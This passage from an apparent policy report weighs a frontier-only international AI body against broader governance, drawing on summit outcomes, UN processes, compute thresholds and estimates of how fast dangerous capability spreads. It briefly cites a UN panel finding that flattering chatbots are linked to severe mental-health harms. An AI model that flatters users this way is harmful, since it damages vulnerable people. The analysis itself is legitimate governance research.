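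Applying the factors roughly to two of these areas shows how such results can arise. Suppose a government requires cloud companies to report any customer who rents enough computing power for a frontier training run. All four factors favour making such rules international. The externalities are large, because the model could harm people anywhere. Arbitrage is easy, because a developer can rent computers in another country without moving its staff. Few governments employ people who can interpret a cloud company's records. The largest cloud companies operate in many countries, so they would benefit from a single way of identifying customers and counting computation.

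Suppose an employer uses a hiring program that unfairly rejects women. The people it harms mostly live in the country where the employer is recruiting. The employer cannot escape that country's discrimination law by running the software abroad, because the law applies to the job. Only uneven capacity clearly favours international work, since poorer countries have fewer specialists who can audit such a program and could use foreign help. The argument from interoperability is less clear. A company that sells the program in thirty countries would like to pass one test, but the countries may protect different groups and define discrimination differently.

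Dennis and colleagues measured what states gain by acting together, so an area can score low even if the harm is serious. Their results would not persuade critics of the Bletchley summit that discrimination matters less than cyberattacks. The results do support the British government's claim that domestic policy can handle much of this harm. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that collaborated on the paper, concludes that the low-scoring areas belong at the national level or need less international work.

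However, the five high-scoring areas do not match the boundary of frontier AI. Content provenance matters for any program that makes convincing pictures, including cheap ones, and a hospital's chatbot can cause an incident worth reporting. Chip distribution, on which Belfield would base a treaty, is among the areas with lower or mixed benefits, plausibly because the few countries that control the supply can restrict it without a treaty and have little to gain from sharing the decision. The framework therefore supports international work on several tasks that a frontier body might perform, but it does not show that this work should be limited to frontier AI.

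States can cooperate through a standards body or the existing network of safety institutes, so a strong reason to cooperate is not in itself a reason to create a single organisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists drawbacks to cooperation: limits on sovereignty, less experimentation with different rules, and long negotiations between countries with different priorities. A central body would have to produce enough extra benefit to justify these drawbacks.

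### A general treaty with specific protocols

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the framework convention, a legal form that could connect a narrow body to a wide subject. States complete this kind of treaty in two steps. They first agree on a convention that sets objectives, places broad duties on its parties and creates permanent organs, usually a secretariat and a regular conference of the parties. They then make the duties precise in later agreements, called protocols. The usual alternative is to negotiate a separate treaty for each problem, without creating institutions to deal with the next one.

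In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states promised to take appropriate measures to protect the ozone layer, and two years later the Montreal Protocol limited particular chemicals. A convention on AI might similarly commit its parties to share the technology's benefits and reduce its severe risks. One protocol could then create an inspectorate for large training runs, and another could set up a system for reporting incidents.

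Framework conventions are easier to conclude because states accept vague duties more readily than precise ones, but vague duties are also easier to ignore. Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid that combines a wide scope with specific obligations on the issues where states already agree. The negotiators of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, put detailed rules on transport into the convention itself and left the dispute over liability for a protocol.

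A framework convention could also reassure countries that have no frontier developer. Powerful states can usually choose whom they negotiate with on each issue, but a conference of the parties guarantees every member a place in later talks. A country that gained nothing directly from a protocol on training runs might still accept it if the same conference would discuss access to computing power the following year.

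The link between the convention and its protocols can also cause trouble, because most protocols admit only states that have joined the parent convention. Under that rule, the United States and China would have to accept the general treaty before joining the frontier protocol, and a dispute over the treaty's technology transfer terms might keep one of them out of both. Negotiators could avoid this by opening the protocol to states outside the convention, as some framework agreements do, but countries without frontier developers would then lose some of their bargaining power.

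The Council of Europe's convention on AI is already a framework convention by name. Villalobos and Maas think it a significant achievement but a poor basis for global rules. It gives little attention to risks from advanced models and makes exceptions for private companies and for activities before deployment. Other states can join only if all the existing parties consent, and many may not want to, having had little part in the negotiations. Brazil stayed out of the Council's 2001 cybercrime convention until 2022, and India had still not joined when Villalobos and Maas wrote, partly because neither had helped to draft it. If a few states set up a frontier body and invite everyone else later, other states may likewise delay or refuse to join.

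### The argument for improving existing institutions

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, would rather strengthen the institutions that already work on AI than create a new central one. They describe the existing institutions as a weak regime complex, in which a few organisations draw on each other's work but most operate separately. They think this separation matters little between diplomats negotiating about autonomous weapons and engineers writing risk standards for businesses, who have little to coordinate. It matters more for shared principles, where separate efforts have contradicted each other.

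They attribute the weakness to two causes. States see AI as a source of military and economic advantage and cannot be sure that rivals will keep their promises. The institutions that might reassure states also have overlapping mandates and procedures that have not adapted to a larger membership. A new organisation would face both problems from the start.

Roberts and colleagues argue that an "IAEA for AI" would need unprecedented powers, because AI policy has no agreed boundaries and affects every sector. They add that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology. These arguments are strong against a body for all AI but weaker against the agency Belfield proposes, which would need authority over only a few very large training runs. He also finds the supply chain for advanced chips more concentrated than the one for fissile material.

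Their political argument also applies to a frontier body. They accept that an agreement among China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, because so much of the ability to develop AI is in those places. Governing only frontier AI therefore removes most of the parties from the negotiation, but it keeps the two that trust each other least. The three also favour different kinds of regulation, and rivalry is especially intense over the most advanced models.

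The Global Partnership on AI, which 15 founding countries launched in 2020, gives their doubts some support. Roberts and colleagues found that it had made little progress towards meaningful governance despite its small membership. The partnership is an imperfect test, because its founders wanted it to support ethical uses of AI and gave it no regulatory powers. But it shows that a small group can fail to agree on strict rules even when China is not a member.

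Roberts and colleagues propose that existing institutions align their targets, share information and agree on ways to resolve conflicts. Their model is climate policy, where governments relied more on action by cities, companies and individual states after the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a meaningful global agreement, with the IPCC's assessments as a shared basis. For AI, they suggest that the G20 delegate expert work to the OECD, as it did on tax. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) also argues for expanding distributed governance rather than consolidating it, on the grounds that only networks can respond to AI's pace.

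Better coordination would not give any of these institutions much power over a company, though. A well-informed OECD committee still could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Roberts and colleagues themselves report that fewer than a quarter of the countries that adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had worked with UNESCO on the tools to implement it. The tax precedent also looks weaker since the United States withdrew from the resulting agreement.

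Their position leaves some room for a narrow body, because they would allow new institutions that fill gaps, though as a lower priority than improving existing ones. International testing of frontier models may be such a gap, depending on how much the network of national safety institutes can do without a common authority.

### Whether a narrow body can widen

If a frontier body could take on more subjects after proving itself, its critics would have less reason to worry about what its first mandate left out. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an encouraging precedent. The G7 founded it in 1989 to combat money laundering. In October 2001, after the 11 September attacks, its members added terrorist financing, and in 2012 they revised its standards to cover the financing of weapons proliferation. Ministers renewed its mandate for fixed periods until 2019, when they made it open-ended.

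Several things made this growth easy. FATF has no founding treaty, so its members could change its mandate without ratification by national parliaments. The United States, its most powerful member, badly wanted the 2001 extension. The new subjects also needed much the same tools as the old one. A bank that identifies its customers and reports suspicious payments can help catch a drug trafficker or someone funding a bombing.

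A frontier body could probably widen in the same way, by applying its tools to new problems. Evaluators who test models for hacking skill could also test them for skill at manipulating people. But those tools would be little help in judging a welfare agency's fraud software or deciding who should compensate a dismissed clerk. FATF gained new reasons to watch payments without becoming a general banking regulator, whereas the critics of a frontier body want something closer to a general regulator of AI.

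The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adapted less well, even though it has the structure that Villalobos and Maas recommend. States adopted it in 1980 as a general treaty with protocols on particular weapons, and added protocols on blinding lasers in 1995 and explosive remnants of war in 2003. But its members decide by consensus, so any state that expects to lose from a new rule can block it. Members failed to agree on cluster munitions in 2011. They began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, and in July 2026 the UN Secretary-General was still calling for controls on them.

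The IAEA's powers over nuclear material grew much stronger, but it did not take on chemical or biological weapons. According to Roberts and colleagues, it gained substantive powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, eleven years after its foundation, and the shared fear of nuclear war helped. Supporters of a modest AI body can hope for a similar sequence, in which it starts by collecting reports and later gains the right to inspect, which would deepen its work more than broaden it.

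All three cases suggest that founders should decide how a body can change before deciding everything it will do. Simple amendment rules and votes that no single member can block would make its mandate easier to expand. They would also worry the states that most need to join, since a government may accept a small mandate because it can veto a larger one.

### What happened to safety at the AI summits

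The summits that began at Bletchley Park are a more direct test, because each later host chose a broader agenda than the British government had. From Paris onwards, many more governments endorsed the results.

| Summit | Main subjects | Endorsement | Main commitments on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Identify shared risks and develop national policies to manage them |
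| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU for the ministers' statement; 16 companies for a separate set of commitments | Governments to work on shared risk thresholds; companies to set their own and hold back models that would exceed them |
| Paris, February 2025 | Access, jobs, energy use, market concentration and trust | About 60 signatories, including China and India; the United States and Britain declined | General support for safe and trustworthy AI, with no new thresholds |
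| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, skills, science, economic growth and trusted AI | More than 80 governments, including the United States and China | Voluntary measures, with no new limits on frontier models |

Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

The safety commitments weakened after Seoul, but not every time the scope grew. Seoul's agenda was wider than Bletchley's, yet it produced the most specific promise of the series, in which companies undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. IAPS's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a summary of an earlier paper led by Oxford researchers, credits such early results to the summits' format, their regular schedule and their ability to obtain concrete commitments. None of these requires an agenda limited to frontier AI.

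American politics changed a good deal between the Seoul and Paris summits. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, where his vice-president warned against excessive regulation. Chatham House, the London think tank, describes an American government that prefers to shield its industry from regulation, a European Union that has moved from safety towards competitiveness, and smaller powers that are less eager for strict rules because they worry about access to advanced AI. Each of these changes would have weakened even a text limited to frontier AI. Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement is more directly linked to the agenda, since the British government complained that the statement did not adequately address national security.

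The summits' membership and agenda both grew from Paris onwards, so we cannot tell from the summits alone which did more damage. Given the trade-off between breadth and depth, we should expect eighty governments to agree to weaker terms than thirty, even on the same subject. Some of the decline may also reflect what Seoul had already achieved. A company that has promised to set thresholds has less to offer at the next meeting, where the useful work would be to check whether it has kept the promise.

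The wider agenda probably made it easier for governments to neglect frontier safety once they had other reasons to do so. A host with no safety commitments to announce would obviously have failed at a summit devoted only to frontier safety. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi could instead point to agreements on access and growth.

A year after the original paper on the summits, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) recommended two tracks of participation, so that a larger public event would not displace sustained work on frontier AI. It also called for technical meetings and a more durable secretariat, because the series still depended on informal arrangements and on whatever each host wanted to discuss. The proposal is a small version of the third view, since it would keep the wide meeting, with its legitimacy and many members, and protect a narrower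 meeting from the wide one's agenda.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has meanwhile built a broad track for AI governance. In its final report of 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI proposed an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, which it wanted to meet twice a year, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026). The General Assembly created both in 2025 but provided for fewer meetings of the dialogue. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will hold its second in New York in May 2027. It has no mandate to meet again after that, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

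The Geneva session was the first international forum on AI to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. More than 1,500 written submissions preceded it. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. An organisation that answers to all governments would therefore probably spend much of its effort on training, infrastructure and access. That is reasonable for countries with little AI to regulate, but it supports the fear that a universal body would give frontier risks less attention than a specialised one.

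The scientific panel has 40 members and a three-year remit. Its first report covers frontier models as well as subjects ranging from economics and human rights to child safety. It found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind, and it documented links between flattering chatbots and severe mental health harms. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel has been able to study frontier models under a broad mandate, although restricting those models would take much more agreement than describing their dangers.

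Chatham House doubts that the UN can go further. The UN cannot override governments on technology, its budget is shrinking, and it usually decides by consensus, which tends to reduce an agreement to what the least willing member will accept. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise had a more modest hope. One compared the UN to an orchestra conductor, in that it would coordinate existing institutions without writing new frameworks itself.

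*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, suggests that those institutions may be less divided than they look. It reports on 1,041 policy documents that nine international bodies produced over a decade, among them the UN, the OECD, NATO, the African Union and the G20. The documents converged on similar priorities, including accountability for algorithms, workforce adaptation, data protection, security cooperation, and uses of AI in climate and health policy, although Turobov's team had expected the bodies to split along geopolitical lines.

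The bodies still differ over methods, including how to make decisions that use AI transparent. Documents from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) rely on officials who authorise the use of AI in decisions, while those from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) require that citizens learn when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turobov calls these approaches functionally equivalent because each lets people examine and contest a decision. He thinks this convergence will outlast a negotiated treaty, since no single government can undo it by withdrawing.

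If he is right, most AI policy does not need a central body. But his evidence is about what the documents recommend, and he does not explain how his team coded them. Telling a citizen that a computer rejected her application does not by itself give her a way to appeal. A shared priority can also mean little. Roberts and colleagues note that all G20 members support fairness in AI, yet China permits technology that recognises people's ethnicity, in the name of social stability, while the European Union restricts facial recognition.

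Turobov's list also raises a problem for the hybrid treaty. Villalobos and Maas want specific obligations on subjects where states already converge, but Turobov's priorities do not include tests or limits for frontier models. Negotiators who followed this advice literally might write precise rules on data protection and leave frontier models to a later protocol that is never adopted.

### Competition for attention

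The narrow and broad tracks already share people and evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from an expert panel that governments formed after the Bletchley summit, according to the law firm Wiggin. Bengio leads that panel and co-chairs the UN's. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the two panels' reports had helped different forums agree on a common list of risks. Specialists in frontier safety have also used broad events to reach a larger audience. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative placed three panels on AI safety in the main programme of AI for Good, a UN summit in Geneva, according to the initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter*.

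Institutions can share evidence more easily than they can share diplomats' time. Over about six weeks in the summer of 2026, governments could attend a G7 summit, the Global Dialogue, AI for Good, another UN technology forum in the same week, and a large conference in Shanghai. A foreign ministry with two officials who understand AI cannot follow all these meetings and also negotiate a treaty on training runs. Cihon and colleagues made this point about fragmentation in general. A new frontier body would add to the burden unless it replaced some existing meetings.

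Rivalry between blocs may draw more attention than the choice between a body for all AI and one for frontier AI alone. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to host in Shanghai. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories focused on supply chains for chips, AI and rare minerals. Neither is a safety body for frontier models. Several participants in the discussion feared that the two together would divide AI governance further into two camps, which would make it harder to bring the two main developers of frontier AI into any single organisation.

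## Does dangerous capability stay with a few developers and large training runs?

Defining frontier AI as the most capable models at a given time keeps the number of covered developers small, but a dangerous model drops out once enough better ones exist. A fixed threshold of danger would keep that model covered, but the number of developers could grow as training gets cheaper. How much this matters depends on how fast abilities spread from the largest training runs to smaller ones. Researchers have tried to measure that speed since Ho, Barnhart and colleagues warned about scope in 2023.

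### How many models each definition covers

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, defines both frontier and large-scale models in its database, *Data on AI Models*. A frontier model is one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. A large-scale model is any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Only the frontier threshold rises as developers train larger models. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but developers released more than 40 such models in 2023.

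Kumar and Manning's April 2025 forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made a similar comparison for higher thresholds, including the European Union's 10^25 FLOP and the 10^26 FLOP that California also uses.

| Definition | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
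| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | Not given | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 a year |

To get these numbers, Kumar and Manning projected that the total computation used for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that developers would spend 30 to 40 per cent of it on training models for release, and would divide that share between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023. They set the growth rate by weighting two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, according to their own judgement. Their data miss many models well below the frontier, so the medians for fixed thresholds are probably somewhat low. But they also count models that European or American law would not cover because the developers offer them only elsewhere, for example in China. An international body could not ignore those models, although a national regulator can.

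Models outnumber developers because one company can train several. Epoch AI has listed 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP, up to mid-2025, and 22 more that might belong on the list. Twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The twelve are based in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. Many of the compute figures are rough. Where a company had disclosed too little, Epoch AI inferred the training compute from a model's test scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when tested on models whose training compute was known.

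Twelve developers are already more than the five to ten companies Belfield expected a frontier body to oversee. If each developer continued to account for about three models on the list, Kumar and Manning's forecast of 165 models would imply about 60 developers by the end of 2028. The ratio may well rise, since the leading companies release models often, but the fixed European threshold would still be unlikely to cover as few as ten developers. Only two models on the mid-2025 list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and, less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A threshold at that level would have kept the body very small in 2025, but under the forecast it would only delay the growth by a few years.

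### The arithmetic of a fixed capability

These counts leave out models that acquire a dangerous ability without crossing the threshold at all. Suppose that the ability to plan and carry out a serious cyberattack first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Better algorithms and data then reduce the training compute needed for the same ability by a factor g every year. After t years, a developer needs 10^26 / g^t FLOP. This reaches 10^25 when

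t = ln 10 / ln g.

If g is 3, then after about 2.1 years a developer can train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the original compute. From then on, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP no longer reliably covers the capability it was chosen to cover.

A relative threshold fails sooner, because it rises while the compute needed for the old ability falls. According to Kumar and Manning, the training compute of frontier models has grown four to five times a year over the past decade. Suppose the body supervises every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and the largest run grows 4.5 times a year. If the compute needed for the ability falls by a factor of g each year, a model that reproduces it with the least compute possible falls below the threshold after ln 10 / ln (4.5g) years.

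| Yearly fall in compute for the same ability (g) | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until the cheapest version is outside a relative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Even the original model stops meeting the relative definition after about a year and a half, when the largest training run has grown tenfold. If the largest runs stopped growing, the relative threshold would stop rising, and the two columns would be the same.

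To keep covering the ability, the body would have to divide its threshold by g every year, whereas Belfield wanted the threshold to rise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes what this means for monitoring. At g = 3, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The cost falls even faster than the compute, because a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Governments that want to detect training to a given level of ability must therefore monitor more and more computers, or a large share of them from the start.

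### Where the rates come from

The rate of 3 comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and not the later stages, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. A later review, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives the estimate a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64. At a rate of 1.5, the tenfold fall would take more than five years.

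The rate of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, soon become too easy, so old and new models are hard to compare. The researchers therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the difference between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, with a score of about 50 per cent when the two are equal.

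They then related each model's capability C to its training compute F with the equation C = k log F + b, where k is the gain in capability from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they needed models that differed in size but not in method, and had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series. The estimates of k averaged 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

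The result is sensitive to k. The second Llama family gives a rate of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Their overall range is from 1, at which thresholds would never weaken, to 50, at which the tenfold fall would take seven months. Two other methods in the same paper gave central estimates of 9 and 10.

The rates of 16 and 60 come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher measured how quickly later models reach an existing level of ability with less compute, including any help they get from earlier models. He calls this catch-up, and it is the more relevant quantity for a body worried about the spread of dangerous abilities. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level,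 he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model.

The lines implied that the compute needed fell each year by anywhere from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold. The median was 16-fold, and a mean weighted by Scher's own judgement was close to 60-fold. He explains in the full post how a single model can distort a line. Grok-3 was the first model in his data to reach one level, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute. The gap arose because Grok-3 had used a great deal of compute for what it could do, not because algorithms had improved that much in a week.

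One critic suspected that Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 accounted for most of the result. When Scher removed both, the mean fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still expected the method to overstate progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. But the critic's own forecast for the year to September 2026 implied that the compute needed for one level of ability would fall roughly thirteenfold, compared with Scher's twentyfold. On that measure, they disagreed less about the likely rate than about how well the data supported it.

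Scher's overall estimate is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. The Epoch AI review, whose author had worked on some of the earlier estimates, offers a guess of 10 that could easily change, with an interval from 2 to 50. At a factor of 2, the tenfold fall takes 3.3 years, and at 200 it takes about five months. A treaty drafter cannot learn from these studies whether a threshold will last until the first review conference. The central estimates do suggest that the threshold would be out of date before a treaty as slow as the Kyoto Protocol could take effect.

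### Who benefits from the falling cost

These rates are averages and may not apply equally to small and large developers. Epoch AI's review describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements also work better at large scale, much of the measured progress depends on having a large training run, and a company with little compute would catch up more slowly than the averages imply. But the experiment stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of 10^26, so it is weak evidence about frontier models.

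Developers can also make capable models with less computation through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and took about 3 per cent of the computation. Someone still has to train the large model first, and the small developer needs access to its outputs. If distillation accounts for much of the fall in computation, leading companies could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities by watching for customers who collect outputs on a large scale, but they have no similar way to stop a rival from discovering a better algorithm.

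Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, go further and argue that developers with small budgets will come close to the best models even if the leaders keep multiplying their spending. Their reason is diminishing returns. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. They use the published formula

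L = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is training compute in FLOP and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove.

They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 a year, which at first buys about 10^20 FLOP, with a leader who starts with the same budget and multiplies it by 3.6 every year. Both use the same hardware and algorithms, which improve by factors of 1.4 and 2.8 a year. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9 times a year and the leader's about 14 times. Under these assumptions, the difference in loss between their models grows for a little over three years, to a peak of about 0.20. It then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the small developer, and to about 0.01 after twenty.

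The date on which a follower reaches a dangerous level of capability matters more to a safety body than the gap between leader and follower. On the same assumptions, it would take about ten years before $1,000 was enough to train a system as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP at the start, but less than three and a half years for a developer with $10 million. The model therefore predicts that a fairly ordinary company could train a dangerous system within the time it takes to negotiate a treaty, though it does not predict that individuals will soon do so at home.

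Several assumptions favour the small developer. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the leader's advantage lasts much longer and peaks only after about ten years. A small difference in loss can also produce a large difference in performance when a task has many steps, as a cyberattack does. If one AI model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent, the first completes a fifty-step task in about 60 per cent of attempts and the second in about 8 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues accept that leaders stay ahead longer on such tasks, and doubt that their model applies to contests, where a slight advantage can decide the winner.

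They are also unsure about models that learn from trial and error or from data written by other models, because these models are no longer just approaching the limit of how well human text can be predicted. Developers now rely heavily on both methods.

The evidence from actual models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best commercial models with those that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens (pieces of words) and found that the gap in test scores had narrowed quickly, which shows that good models became cheap to run. They also looked for the same trend in training, using a model's number of parameters as a stand-in because they had no estimates of training compute. That gap was constant or perhaps growing, but they called the data inconclusive. The evidence for convergence is therefore stronger for users than for developers.

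### Progress without larger training runs

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) questions whether training compute will remain a good sign of danger, even for the most advanced models. Laws based on it assume that developers make models more capable mainly by pretraining them on more data with more chips. Early in 2025 there were reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. A shortage of good text was one suspected cause, though other researchers disputed that pretraining had reached a limit. Meanwhile, companies were getting better results from "reasoning" models, which use more computation while answering a question.

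Caputo uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the highest ability that developers can reach through pretraining alone. If the leading developers couldn't get past it, they would need fewer new chips, and catching up would become cheaper. Many more companies would reach the same level and look for different ways past it. A regulator would then face more developers and find it harder to predict which was about to produce something dangerous. Export controls on chips would also become much less effective.

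Events since then support Caputo's point about the sources of progress better than his scenario of a crowded plateau. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose about twice as fast after the spring of 2024 as before, and that every record-setting model after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Their method for detecting such changes gives many false alarms in simulations, but their data show no sign of a plateau.

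More capable models did not always take more training compute. According to Epoch AI's review, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched Grok 4, released about a month earlier, with around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI has also estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and less capable OpenAI model, so a rule that ranked OpenAI's models by training compute would probably have put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

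An even stronger example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 in September 2025 on the index that Scher used, with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. In February, Grok-3 had scored between 45 and 50 with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a hundred times as much. DeepSeek's model fell below both the European and the Californian compute thresholds. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because the compute figures leave out the later stages of training and the computation a reasoning model uses to answer, but a compute threshold leaves out most of that too.

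Caputo suggests counting all the compute used to develop and run a model. Cloud companies could report any customer who spends more on running a model than its developer spent on training it. This would reveal an expensive effort to get exceptional results from an existing model, but it would probably miss ordinary misuse, which can be very cheap. Scher cites research in which language models developed working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) for about $24 per success.

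Caputo proposes that regulators in a field with many developers track methods as well as companies, since there are likely to be fewer new techniques than firms using them. Regulators could assess similar models as a group and run automated tests at low cost. A central body could then supervise many more than ten developers, but its supervision would be less thorough and would work badly if a small company made an unexpected discovery.

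### What remains concentrated

Training compute was still highly concentrated when Kumar and Manning examined it. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest accounted for about 90 per cent of the training compute in their data. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, accounted for about 37 per cent. The largest model's share has varied, from 46 per cent in 2020 to 15 per cent in 2022, so the data show no steady trend towards a single developer. Kumar and Manning expected more companies to train at the largest scale, and gave xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers.

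However, a newcomer has to keep spending to keep up. If the largest training run grows 4.5 times a year, a company that matches it once and then doesn't increase its compute will have less than a quarter of the leader's compute after one year and about a twentieth after two. Caputo notes that companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure, and he expects the leaders to look for new methods that also work better with more compute. They can use their compute for longer reasoning, generating training data with existing models, or automating research. Each would give companies with more chips an advantage in capability, even if pretraining no longer did.

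The leaders were also close to each other. On the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, the ten best models in late 2025 lay within about 0.2 units, while the frontier had been rising by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth model was about four months behind the first. The ten included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. A body that closely supervised one company would therefore learn about most new abilities only slightly before the other companies had them, and it would have to supervise all the leading companies to delay anything.

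Dangerous capability can be concentrated among a few leading developers and still spread quickly to others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that automated AI research might speed up algorithmic progress. If it does, both the concentration and the spread could increase, because the leaders would have the most computers to run automated researchers, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall faster for anyone who learned their methods. A body that governs only frontier AI can therefore expect to find the newest dangers in a few places for some time, but it can't expect to stop them from spreading.

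### How much time a frontier body could buy

Supporters of a frontier body can accept all this and still argue that the body only needs to give defenders a head start. Gundlach and colleagues similarly describe a "governance window" in which trusted organisations learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them, but they add that it also lets small groups accumulate power.

How long the head start lasts depends largely on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models lagged the frontier by about four months. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, estimated a lag of four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks. A freely available model may therefore match a leading company's dangerous model within months. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy the freely available model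 and remove its safeguards, and no authority can recall it.

This lag is shorter than most of the periods in the arithmetic above because those show how long it takes before a developer can reproduce an ability with a tenth of the compute. In four months, algorithmic progress at a rate of 3 a year reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.4, and a rate of 60 a year reduces it by a factor of 4. A follower helped only by algorithmic progress would therefore still need between a quarter and about 70 per cent of the leader's compute to catch up in that time. Developers who catch up with much less must have trained more efficiently than the leader to begin with or learned from the leader's outputs.

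Part of the lag therefore depends on policy. Where the follower is itself a large developer, a central body could supervise it and ask it to delay publishing a dangerous model's parameters. Leading companies could also restrict distillation. If both measures worked, the longer periods in the table would apply, and defenders might have one or two years at the slower rates. But every large open-weight developer, including those in China, would have to take part, because a single published model would end the delay.

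Suppose that, without such an agreement, a body tests a model two months before its release and finds that it can break into industrial control systems. Defenders then have those two months plus the measured lag of four to seven months, or six to nine months in total. If testing takes one month and the members take another to agree on a response, four to seven months remain. Well-run organisations can patch their software in that time, but hospitals and power companies with old equipment that they can't easily switch off may need longer.

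The head start also varies by field. Open-weight models may catch up quickly in programming and slowly in a branch of biology for which little data is public, so the average lag is a poor guide to any particular danger. Leading developers may keep a dangerous ability secret for months, which lengthens their own head start but helps outside defenders only if somebody tells them about it. Warning every power company about a new form of attack also risks informing the attackers.

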